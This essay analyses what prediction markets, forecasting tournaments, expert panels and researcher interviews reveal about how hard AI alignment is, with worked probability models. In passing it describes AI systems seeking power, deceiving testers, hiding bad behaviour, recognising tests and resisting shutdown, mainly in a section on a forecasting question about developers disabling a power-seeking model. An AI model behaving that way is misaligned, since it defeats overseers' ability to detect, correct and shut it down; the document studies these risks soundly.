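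In April 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave the control problem a 10% chance of being solved before AGI. They also gave a 59% chance of a positive outcome if anyone created superintelligence. Different people may have answered the two questions, but forecasters as a group can't have thought that a good outcome required a recognised solution before AGI.

| Question | Platform | Who or what decides | Nearest sense of "hard" | Latest forecast |
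|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem solved before weak AGI | Metaculus | Credible opinion | Chance in time | 1% (October 2024) |
| OpenAI announces a solution by June 2027 | Metaculus | OpenAI | Chance in time | 1% (218 forecasters, June 2026) |
| Share of experts in 2029 who call techniques sufficient | Metaculus | Surveyed experts | Reliability | 19.8% (37 forecasters, June 2026) |
| OpenAI says before 2030 that it can align superintelligence | Manifold | OpenAI's leaders | Reliability | 21% (12 traders) |
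| OpenAI says after 2027 that it can't yet | Manifold | OpenAI's leaders | Chance in time | 23% (24 traders) |
| Consensus on a safety plan a year after AGI | Manifold | Three AIs, checked against experts | Chance in time and adoption | 35% (10 traders) |
| Humans extinct five years after AGI | Metaculus | Survival | All six, mixed | 1% (168 forecasters, 2026) |

Prediction platforms also have separate questions about adoption. One on Metaculus was whether a leading AI lab would have no internal safety team in 2026, and by June 2026 it had resolved Yes.

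### "Solved before AGI" is a race

A simple model shows how much a forecast of this kind depends on the date of AGI.

Suppose that in every year there is the same chance of someone finding a solution, and likewise for AGI, and that the two are independent. Call the yearly rates a and g. The average wait for a solution is then 1/a years, and for AGI 1/g years. The probability that no solution has arrived by time t is e^(−at), so the probability that one arrives in the short interval just after t is a·e^(−at) dt. The solution comes first only if AGI hasn't arrived by then, which has probability e^(−gt). Multiply the two and add up over all possible times:

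P(solution first) = ∫₀^∞ a·e^(−at)·e^(−gt) dt = a / (a + g)

If the average wait is 30 years for a solution to alignment and 30 years for AGI, the chance that the solution comes first is 50%. If the average wait for AGI is only 10 years, the chance falls to (1/30) / (1/30 + 1/10), or 25%, even though alignment is exactly as hard. A forecast of 25% also fits average waits of 3 years for a solution and 1 year for AGI, or 300 years and 100 years.

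The formula can be applied to the control question. In April 2022 the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2037, 15 years away. At a constant rate, a median wait of *m* years means a yearly rate of about 0.69/*m*, so *g* was about 0.046. For the chance of a solution to be 10%, *a* must be one ninth of *g*, or about 0.005. By October 2024 the median date for weak AGI was April 2028, three and a half years away, which makes *g* about 0.2. If *a* stays the same, the chance of solving the control problem before AGI falls to 2.5%.

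The actual forecast was 1%, so earlier AGI dates alone could account for most of the fall from 10%, even if no forecaster had come to think alignment was harder. The same caution applies to the statement about solving alignment before AGI that AE Studio put to researchers in 2024.

The implied rate of 0.005 means an average wait of almost 200 years, which is not a credible forecast. The wait comes out so long because the rates are not really constant or independent. Alignment research has been growing, and better AI can speed it up. A commenter on the *AI risk microdynamics survey* thought it unlikely that people would solve alignment independently of AGI. If the commenter is right, the solution may well arrive soon after AGI, when AI can do much of the work. Leike's plan could succeed in this way.

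On Metaculus, a solution that arrives after AGI but before superintelligence would count as a No. The 2022 essay treats this as a detail, since forecasters then expected a gap of less than six months. In 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was 28 months between weak AGI and superintelligence. That is a long time if thousands of AI researchers are working on the problem, so the 1% is a poor guide to whether people will have a solution when they need it.

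"AGI" has a narrow meaning here too. For weak AGI, Metaculus requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a particular kind of Turing test and do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams. In 2026 the median forecast was September 2027. An AI that could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis might still not qualify, so the threshold may differ from what most readers imagine.

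### Nobody collects on the end of the world

A trader who correctly predicts human extinction cannot collect the winnings. The creator of the 2060 market wrote that such questions mainly show the opinions of people willing to lock up their money indefinitely and of short-term traders betting on other people's opinions.

This affects questions about solving alignment as well as questions about extinction. A trader might believe there is a 30% chance that people solve alignment, a 30% chance that they don't but survive anyway, and a 40% chance that they don't and everyone dies. The trader can only spend winnings in the first two cases, which are equally likely, so a Yes share is worth buying at any price below 50%. A market full of such traders would show 50%, and an outsider who read that price as a probability would think alignment a good deal easier than any of the traders did.

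Forecasters can be scored on a question about human extinction only if humanity survives, so answering 0% earns them the best score whatever they believe. The 1% on Metaculus is therefore weak evidence that forecasters feel safe. In *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the organiser announcing the series gave a personal probability of doom of around 60%, and advised readers to look at how forecasters reason about long-term questions before giving their predictions much weight.

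People on Metaculus do not seem to care only about points. In 2022 they put 41% on a non-positive outcome from superintelligence, which someone protecting a score would not do. The scoring incentive probably matters more to some people than to others, and there is no obvious way to subtract its effect from the published number.

Manifold users have tried to avoid this problem. The 2060 market ran for about a week and then resolved as void, refunding everyone's bets. If people are still here in 2060, a moderator is supposed to restore the bets and have experts grade the answers. One participant complained that this left bad answers with no consequences. It also doesn't solve the original problem, because the answers will be graded only if people survive.

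Several markets make the condition explicit. Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* gave 5% to the explanation that humanity delays AI for long enough, and works desperately enough, to solve alignment first. This could mean that such an effort would fail, that nobody will make it, or that an okay outcome is much more likely to come about more easily. Manifold's *If a huge alignment effort is part of the reason* sets a stricter condition. It is void unless the outcome is okay and a huge effort helped to bring it about, so bets on it would not count if alignment proved hopeless. Its four traders put 58% on the effort involving a new AI paradigm.

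### What a late AGI would tell us about the world

Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend* (2022) seems like the ideal question for anyone who wants to know how much extra time before AGI would help. Its forecasts are below.

| If AGI arrives in | Existential risk |
|---|---|
| October 2022 to 2024 | 50% |
| 2025 to 2029 | 50% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 28% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 16% |
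| 2060 to 2099 | 15% |

The forecast risk is 50% if AGI arrives in 2028 and 16% if it arrives in 2045, but the difference may partly reflect whatever delayed AGI, rather than the extra time. Governments may have agreed to slow down, or AI may have needed several new ideas that also made it easier to understand, and either could lower the risk by itself. The forecasts therefore don't show that delaying AGI from 2028 to 2045 would cut the risk from 50% to 16%, or that alignment is hard mainly for lack of time.

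Here is an extreme example. The world is either cautious or reckless, with equal probability. A cautious world has an 80% chance of getting AGI late and a 10% risk of catastrophe whenever AGI comes. A reckless world has a 20% chance of getting it late and a 50% risk whenever it comes. Then

P(catastrophe | late) = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%
P(catastrophe | early) = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%

Time has no effect on risk here, since the risk in each world is the same at every date. A late arrival is only a sign that the world was probably cautious. The real forecasts no doubt reflect both effects, but a government can't use the table to work out how much risk a pause would remove.

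Manifold had a market with a similar condition, on whether most AI researchers will believe alignment is solved if there is no AI takeoff before 2030. It stood at 34% in January 2025. Without a takeoff, researchers would have had more time, but AI may also have advanced less than expected, and it is easier to believe you have aligned a less capable AI.

In November 2020, LessWrong readers could record probabilities on more than a dozen questions about AGI, several of them about existential catastrophe. Two were conditional, and covered the probability of a catastrophe if the world economy first doubled over four years, and if it first doubled within a single year. One reader expected AI to kill everyone before the economy could grow that fast. To answer either question, he had to assume that his main prediction was wrong, so his pessimism could make his answers look reassuring.

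The same set included a pair of questions that came close to asking about failure by default. Readers gave the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI, and then the probability if everyone in the alignment research community stopped trying to improve AI safety that day. One answered 53% and 93%. Another reader calculated that these answers gave the community about a 43% chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. They left only a 7% chance that everyone and everything else would avert one, including the engineers who build the systems and the possibility that the worry is mistaken. The first respondent thought it over and stood by the 7%.

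Nobody was going to resolve these questions, and the definitions did not prevent misunderstandings. One participant first took the second question to be about a world in which nobody cared about safety, then lowered their estimate after rereading it. Providing a definition evidently prevents fewer misreadings than taking points from people who overlook it.

### Can a bad yardstick still show change?

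Someone who accepts all of this can still defend the platforms as a way to track change. A question's flawed criteria stay the same from year to year, so a change in the forecast should reflect a change in the world or in what people believe about it, just as a bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high still shows whether its owner is losing weight. The platforms also update continuously, unlike most surveys.

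This reply works for some questions but not for "solved before AGI", where the bias changes with AGI timelines, as the fall from 10% to 1% illustrates. Forecasts for questions with a deadline also drift as time passes. The chance that OpenAI announces a solution by June 2027 should fall as that date approaches, even if research is going as well as forecasters expected.

The question about experts in 2029 avoids both difficulties. Its date is fixed, it doesn't mention AGI, and the share of experts can go up or down at any time. It ought to be the best of these questions.

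| Date | Forecasters | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 14 | 23.6% |
| March 2025 | 25 | 29.8% |
| July 2025 | 33 | 30.6% |
| September 2025 | 35 | 40.6% |
| June 2026 | 37 | 19.8% |

Only 14 people forecast on this Metaculus question in its first weeks, and the rise to March may be due more to the 11 who joined than to any news about alignment. Between July and September 2025 the forecast rose by ten points while the number of forecasters grew by two. By the following June the forecast had halved, after another two joined. Existing forecasters may have changed their minds, but the fall spans the months in which Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple announced that they had become more optimistic, so it doesn't obviously track the mood of the field. Every figure in the table also lies well within the forecasters' own uncertainty. In July 2025 the middle half of their combined distribution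 ran from 15.8% to 51.5%. The series could be very informative with a few hundred regular forecasters, but with 37 it is mostly noise.

In *How to make prediction markets useful for alignment work*, an alignment researcher makes a different complaint, that nearly every AI question on the platforms is about when AI will reach some capability, which hardly affects the researcher's daily work. Better questions would be about which recent papers will look correct and valuable in a year or two, or whether some piece of abstract mathematics will ever help with real systems. The researcher suggests that people open markets now on what their own verdicts will be in a few years, and commit to giving those verdicts. This makes good use of a named person's opinion, because that person knows what they mean by "valuable" and traders can ask them.

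A LessWrong user took up the suggestion, opened markets on several research programmes, and announced them in *AI research program prediction markets*. In a discussion of eliciting latent knowledge, one commenter suspected that any practical solution would work only for a restricted class of neural networks, whereas the official challenge requires one that works on almost any network. Another commenter, who had been thinking only of transformers, realised that they understood the problem quite differently and started making a new question.

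## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels ask instead

On a prediction platform, people choose their own questions and may spend only two minutes on each. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose members include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, instead recruits particular people and collects their written reasons along with their forecasts. Four of its projects deal at length with AI: a 2022 tournament, a study of why people disagree about AI risk, a search for more informative questions, and an expert panel that began reporting in 2025.

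In these tournaments and panels, forecasters gave probabilities of catastrophe, dates for advanced AI, and probabilities for events that might change their minds about catastrophe. None of the main results is an estimate of how hard alignment is. Forecasters' beliefs about alignment affect many of these numbers, but so do many of their other beliefs.

### The tournament and the argument that followed

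The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022. Hadshar and the institute count 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 89 were experts. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The arguments did little to reduce the two groups' disagreement about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had done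 about equally well, so track records don't yet show which group to believe.

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

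Participants constantly discussed the difficulty of alignment, in several of the six senses of "hard", but they attached no numbers to these arguments. One concerned participant argued that many competent people had worked on AI safety with very limited progress, a point about effort. Another thought coordination between countries and companies looked hard too, which is closer to adoption. A sceptic replied that AI experts understate the merit of "very good but not perfect guardrails", a point about reliability.

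The institute later noticed the gap. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), its report on the search for better questions, says that sceptics tended to see alignment as a technical problem much like others that people have solved. The report suggests that there may be useful questions to find about how easy alignment is.

### What a 5% chance of catastrophe can hide

A forecast that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe combines at least four judgements. People have to build powerful AI (A), it has to be misaligned (M), the problem has to go uncorrected (U), and enough harm has to follow (H). With a vertical bar for "given that",

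P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(M | A) × P(U | A, M) × P(H | A, M, U)

This leaves out catastrophes in which people deliberately use AI as a weapon, which would need a separate term.

Suppose Leila and Anders both put the probability of catastrophe at 5%. The table shows how each arrives at that number, using counts out of 1,000 imagined futures.

| | Leila | Anders |
|---|---|---|
| People build powerful AI | 900 | 900 |
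| It is also misaligned | 720 | 72 |
| Nobody corrects it in time | 60 | 60 |
| Catastrophe follows | 50 | 50 |

Leila thinks powerful AI has an 80% chance of being misaligned, and Anders thinks 8%. Leila expects people to correct the problem 11 times out of 12, while Anders expects them to correct it only once in six, so both forecast about a 7% chance of catastrophe. If difficulty means the chance of failure by default, Leila thinks alignment is ten times as hard as Anders does, but their forecasts of catastrophe don't show this difference.

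The difference would matter a lot to anyone deciding what to fund. If all efforts to catch and correct misaligned systems stopped, Leila's probability of catastrophe would rise from 5% to 60%, because 720 futures would reach the last step instead of 60. Anders's would rise only from 5% to 6%, so he would rather spend the money on preventing misalignment.

A catastrophe forecast sets a minimum for the chance of misalignment given powerful AI, but no useful maximum. Since no factor can exceed 1, that chance must be at least P(catastrophe) / P(A), which for Leila and Anders is 5% / 90%, or about 5.6%. High forecasts are therefore more informative about difficulty than low ones. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 50% must think misalignment is at least as likely as not, but someone who says 0.1% could still think it almost certain.

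Even the first factor depends heavily on definitions. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, despite the extra twenty years. The follow-up defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world as profoundly as that would. Hadshar reports a similar drop among the experts, from 45.5% to 25%. Some people answered only one of the two questions, but much of the difference was probably due to the definition.

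The disagreement study makes it possible to fill in part of the formula with real figures. Powerful AI there meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and the median concerned participant 88%. So the first factor can't explain why the concerned group's final probability of catastrophe was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Dividing it out leaves roughly 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. (Medians from separate questions don't divide exactly, so these are approximations.)

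Some of the remaining disagreement has nothing to do with alignment. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, as an existential catastrophe, and sceptics repeatedly pointed out how hard it would be to kill everybody. When the question was about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe, although alignment is equally hard in both questions. The concerned group's median was 32%.

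Timing also explains some of the gap. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that at least one of a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including misuse, would happen within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The two groups disagreed far less about this than about 2100, so it is hard to read the sceptics' 0.12% as a judgement that alignment is easy.

Changes in a catastrophe forecast are just as easy to misread, because forecasters can lower their probabilities without thinking that alignment has become easier. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs during the study, and nobody in that group raised theirs. None of the six mentioned progress in alignment research. Three said that politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had reconsidered how often humans had driven other species extinct, one had moved some probability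 from existential catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason.

### Will developers shut an AI down for seeking power?

Participants in the disagreement study also looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points only to about 21.5.

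For *Conditional Trees*, the institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Fifteen of the experts suggested signs directly related to alignment. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions and had small groups rate 13 of them in depth, along with some popular questions from prediction platforms.

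The researchers measured each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate. An answer that would change the estimate a lot adds little to this value if the forecaster thinks that answer is very unlikely. They expressed the value as a percentage of the theoretical maximum, which a question would reach only if its answer settled whether extinction would happen.

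One of the 13 is whether, by 2050, developers will try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems because it has sought power. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop and must have acted autonomously. Qualifying behaviours include requisitioning a lot of computing power, opening a bank account, trying to manipulate people, hacking, and resisting its developers' attempts to restrict it.

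| | Experts (5) | Superforecasters (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 54% | 38% |
| Average multiple of extinction risk after a yes | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Share of maximum value of information | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Rank in the comparison of 13 questions | 4th | 3rd |

The full group of 11 experts put the chance of extinction at 17% on average. Applying the multiples to that figure gives about 24% after a yes and about 10% after a no. By comparison, the platform question on whether OpenAI will announce a solution to superintelligence alignment by mid-2027 scored 0.28% among the superforecasters. With so few raters, none of the differences between the 13 questions was statistically significant, so the ranks are only suggestive.

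Someone can find the question informative without knowing what a yes would mean for alignment. A yes requires that a system seeks power and that developers notice and shut it down. Suppose there are two worlds in which developers always respond once they notice. In the first, a system has an 80% chance of seeking power, and developers have a 50% chance of noticing if it does. In the second, a system has only a 40% chance of seeking power, but developers are certain to notice if it does. The chance of a yes is 40% in both worlds, but the first also has a 40% chance of power-seeking that nobody notices.

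A yes could therefore be a sign of worse alignment or of better detection, and so could a rise in the forecast from 54% to 70% next year. A no could mean that the systems behaved well, that they hid their bad behaviour, or that developers caught one and decided it was too profitable to switch off. The experts would be less worried after a no, so they presumably consider good behaviour the most likely explanation.

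Forecasters may also picture different events. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that, when told to suppose an AI has resisted shutdown, people who expect dangerous AI may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while sceptics may imagine one that meets the criteria only on a technicality. Both events would fit the power-seeking question. It is already unclear how to classify OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it to be deceptive, because deceiving testers may or may not count as manipulation, and cancelling a release may or may not count as disabling a model. Manifold users can bet on a lightly edited version of the question, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, and have put the probability of a yes at 66%.

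Researchers could avoid part of the problem by asking forecasters how often one fixed set of tests will detect power-seeking in each year's leading models. An increase would then be much stronger evidence of worse alignment, provided that models had not learned to recognise the tests.

### What became of the suggestions about difficulty

Some experts interviewed for *Conditional Trees* raised the difficulty of alignment itself. One wanted to know whether the problem would prove difficult by some measure obtained from safety researchers. The question writers turned this into a survey of the leaders of alignment organisations in 2070. The answer is yes if the leaders' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2100 is above 10%, or if experts judge that someone has proved a central alignment problem computationally intractable. The question therefore mostly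 measures estimated catastrophe risk, which again combines all four factors. For example, the answer would probably be no if alignment proved extremely hard but researchers solved it in 2069.

Another expert described a future in which alignment is a real problem, most economically useful systems would be dangerous, and politicians pay little attention. Of the 75 questions, the one based on this scenario comes closest to asking directly about difficulty. It covers the three years after the world's total spending on computing power for machine learning reaches $1 trillion. For the answer to be yes, more than half of an expert panel must strongly agree in that period that "alignment appears to be difficult" and that most systems built in an economically useful way would be dangerous. AI safety must also come up much less often in the US Congress than Covid did in 2021.

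The experts gave this a 19% chance, but on average a yes would multiply their extinction estimates by 4.2. The question had the second-highest score in their group. It doesn't isolate difficulty either, because a yes also requires failure by default and political neglect. The future panel also has to decide for itself what "difficult" means.

The experts' highest-scoring question, at 14.7%, was whether there will still be no aligned AGI in 2070. A yes would raise the experts' extinction estimates by a factor of 1.5 on average and lower the superforecasters' to 0.8 times their original level. McCaslin and colleagues think the superforecasters may have taken the lack of an aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. The experts were apparently more worried about unaligned AGI.

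A less prominent question from the same set is better suited to measuring difficulty. The institute would ask the heads of safety teams in 2030 how likely extinction would be within 20 years if developers trained human-level AI that day with existing techniques. This removes uncertainty about when such AI arrives and specifies the methods developers use. The answer still depends on the chance of correcting a misaligned system and the chance that such a system kills everyone, but it comes much closer to measuring the chance of failure by default than a forecast for 2100 does. The forecasters had to predict only whether the median answer in 2030 would exceed 50%, and asking safety teams the question every year would be more useful.

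### When a later panel supplies the answer

The institute's newest project is a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), caused a dispute relevant to every question whose answer depends on a future poll.

Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one at that time as the best match for reality. On average, the experts predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute announced these averages as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

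One complaint from readers on the Effective Altruism Forum was that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, with AI able to handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. A researcher at the institute answered that people who expected less progress could still choose the slow scenario as the best match, and agreed that the published results should mention this.

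The more serious objection was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who expects 30% of colleagues to choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, however confident they are in that estimate. Likewise, an election forecast that gives a candidate 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The researcher at first defended the use of probabilities, but by early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

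The same mistake would be easy to make with alignment. Suppose a panel predicts what share of its members will say in 2035 that alignment turned out to be hard. One panelist is sure that 40% will say yes. Another thinks there is a 40% chance that everyone will say yes and a 60% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average share of 40%, but the first sees no chance that a majority will say yes, while the second sees a 40% chance. If panelists had to give the median share instead of the average, the second would have to answer zero.

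In April and May 2026 the institute used a better format for a question about AGI. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put this at 80% and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. The institute defined AGI in some detail. Among other requirements, the system must outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

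Using this format for "alignment was hard" would solve the arithmetic problem but leave the ambiguity in the Metaculus question about experts in 2029. Ines, who thinks alignment takes little effort, might still forecast that a majority will call it hard because she expects most of the panel to think about reliability, as Tomas does. A later panel could also be wrong. If the AI systems of 2035 were misaligned but good at hiding it, panelists might well report that alignment had been easy.

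### What the panels said in 2026

The expert panel's survey of May and June 2026 included a question about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows that the median expert's answers depended strongly on how fast AI progresses up to 2030.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
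|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical tasks. Assuming this scenario mostly settles the first factor in the formula, so the 10% is more informative about the other three than an ordinary forecast for 2100 would be. But the 10% also includes misuse. If half of it came from people using AI as a weapon, the minimum chance of misalignment would be about 5%. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress is riskier because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. That reason doesn't imply that the technical problem is harder.

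The experts also gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the superforecasters gave a 70% chance. They most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, neither of which requires an AI that pursues its own goals. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave each of the 24 risks they considered, including misalignment, a more than 5% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes.

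The expert panel also forecast whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave this a 50% chance. As with the power-seeking question, a yes could mean more dangerous systems or more careful governments. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

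## What is known about how respondents understood the questions

The finding that 57% of AI researchers called Russell's problem harder than others measures one kind of difficulty only if most of them meant the same thing by "hard". There are reasons to think they did. AI researchers talk about hard problems every day, usually meaning problems that take a lot of effort. The question asked them to compare Russell's problem with others in their own field, and they all read the same passage just beforehand. People who share a job and a context often understand a vague word the same way without noticing its other meanings.

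The same observation can also support doubts that respondents read the question the same way. If people settle on a meaning without noticing, Ines has no reason to suspect that Tomas settled on a different one, and neither will complain that the question is unclear. A lack of complaints would therefore be poor evidence that they read it the same way.

Only evidence of what respondents had in mind can settle this, and there is surprisingly little of it.

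### The comments AI Impacts collected

In its 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts put two optional boxes after the three Russell questions. Respondents could use one to answer "Do you have any comments on your interpretation of this question?" and the other to say which considerations were important.

AI Impacts explained in its October 2025 FAQ that only a random subset of respondents gets the open questions, which include these comment boxes. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (ESPAI is the survey's acronym) shows that in the first round, each respondent had a random number that determined which boxes they saw. Most comment boxes appeared for about one respondent in ten. Of the 24 boxes for comments on interpretation or considerations, 23 have a rule limiting them to respondents with certain numbers. The printout shows no such rule for the box about interpreting the Russell question,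 so everyone who got that question in 2016 may have seen the box, by design or by mistake. However, AI Impacts warns that the printout lacks some of the rules, so this box may have had one too.

AI Impacts does not seem to have published or analysed any of these comments. Its results page for 2022 and the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues give percentages for the Russell question but don't discuss what people wrote about it. In 2016 AI Impacts also recorded how long respondents spent on the page with Russell's passage of nearly 200 words. Those times could be used to identify people who can't have read the passage properly, such as anyone who left within 15 seconds, but they seem to be unpublished too.

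Grace read some of the comments on the questions about extremely bad outcomes and noticed that a number of respondents had mentioned outcomes comparable to extinction rather than extinction itself. In the FAQ, she lists uncertainty about what respondents imagine as one of the survey's main limitations. Her team also sorted several hundred written answers about which occupations AI will automate last into job categories. The team could sort the Russell comments in roughly the same way, by the sense of "hard" each one uses.

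But Ines probably wouldn't write a comment, because to her "hard" simply means "a lot of work". People who do comment are more likely to have noticed an ambiguity. Their comments could show which readings exist, but not how common each one is.

Some answers show that respondents misread the question. In 2023, 196 of the 2,778 respondents gave an event a lower probability of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one. That is impossible, so Grace and colleagues removed those answers. This check doesn't work for the hardness question, because all five options make sense under any reading.

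### Interviews with 97 AI researchers

Long interviews provide better evidence. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each (*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, 2022). Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. AI Impacts surveyed authors from the same two conferences that summer, so the interviews give some idea of what its respondents may have been thinking.

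Gates asked interviewees to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Gates explained that researchers struggle to turn human preferences into something a system can optimise, then asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended" and that this is dangerous. The argument resembles Russell's point about King Midas, but it concerns designers' intentions rather than humanity's values.

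At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 interviewees (57%) called this argument valid, and 58 called it invalid. Two gave no answer, so at least 18 of the other 95 must have called it both. Some may have changed their minds. Others may have agreed that systems will miss their designers' exact intentions but denied that this is dangerous. A single-choice survey question would have recorded only one answer from each of them.

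Gates also asked whether such systems would have a dangerous incentive to avoid being switched off or restricted. Again 55 people accepted the argument, but among the 68 academics who gave an opinion on both arguments, only 44% accepted both. Russell's passage combines similar arguments, so this makes it more likely that some AI Impacts respondents rated one half of the passage and others rated the other.

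### Rejecting the argument without thinking alignment is easy

The table lists five common reasons for rejecting the alignment argument. The sense of "hard" in the middle column and the compatible belief in the last column are inferred from each reason.

| Reason for rejecting the argument | Nearest sense of "hard" | What the same person could still believe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI development will solve the problem | Failure by default | Solving it will take decades of work |
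| Developers won't choose an objective that causes it | Failure by default | Good objectives are very difficult to write |
| Tests will catch failures before release | Reliability needed | Fixing those failures will be very difficult |
| Alignment doesn't have to be perfect | Reliability needed | Even adequate alignment will take a lot of work |
| People are misaligned too | Reliability needed | AI will be as difficult to align as people are |

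Someone could hold any of these views and still answer "harder" on the AI Impacts survey. For example, a researcher who expects tests to catch failures might think that alignment will take more work than anything else in AI, but developers will have as many attempts as they need. That researcher is also optimistic about adoption, because they assume companies will delay a release until they have fixed what the tests find.

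The hardness question asks respondents to compare alignment with other problems in AI, but none of the five reasons makes that comparison. When researchers explained in their own words why they weren't persuaded, they mostly talked about whether the problem would arise and how much damage it could do. If AI Impacts respondents thought the same way, some may have answered the hardness question by judging how dangerous the problem is.

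Respondents who think alignment doesn't have to be perfect could choose either end of the scale, depending on whether they rate the lower standard they consider sufficient or the perfect alignment in Russell's passage.

Seven interviewees said that safety researchers would first need to know what type of AGI people will build, so some AI Impacts respondents may consider work on Russell's problem premature.

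### Misunderstandings that survived the conversation

Towards the end of many interviews, after most of an hour discussing the subject, Gates asked interviewees whether they would work on alignment research. Gates suspects that they may have understood this as asking whether they had enough freedom to take on a project that was close to their existing research and had something to do with "alignment", as they understood the word. Some took it to mean ethics. Others answered yes because they already worked on the safety of present systems, although Gates was asking about much more advanced ones.

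Their interest in alignment research also had little to do with whether they accepted the alignment argument. Among the 50 people who gave an opinion on both, 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested in alignment research or already doing it, compared with 31% of those who did not. The comparison is somewhat skewed, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, and those who were asked may have been unusually open to the idea. Still, it suggests that some respondents may be thinking about their own skills and funding when AI Impacts asks how valuable it is to work on Russell's problem.

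Many interviewees had probably not formed a firm opinion before the interview. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, though 76% had heard of AI safety. Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 people who replied to a follow-up email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. If one conversation can change people's beliefs, survey answers given a minute after reading Russell's passage may be little more than first reactions.

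The percentages from the interviews are rough. One person did most of the labelling of what interviewees said, and nobody systematically checked the labels. Some interviewees may have agreed with an argument out of politeness to Gates, who presented it. Because Gates didn't ask how hard alignment is compared with other problems in AI, the interviews can't show what share of researchers uses each sense of "hard".

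### How much does familiarity matter?

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether experts know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
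|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

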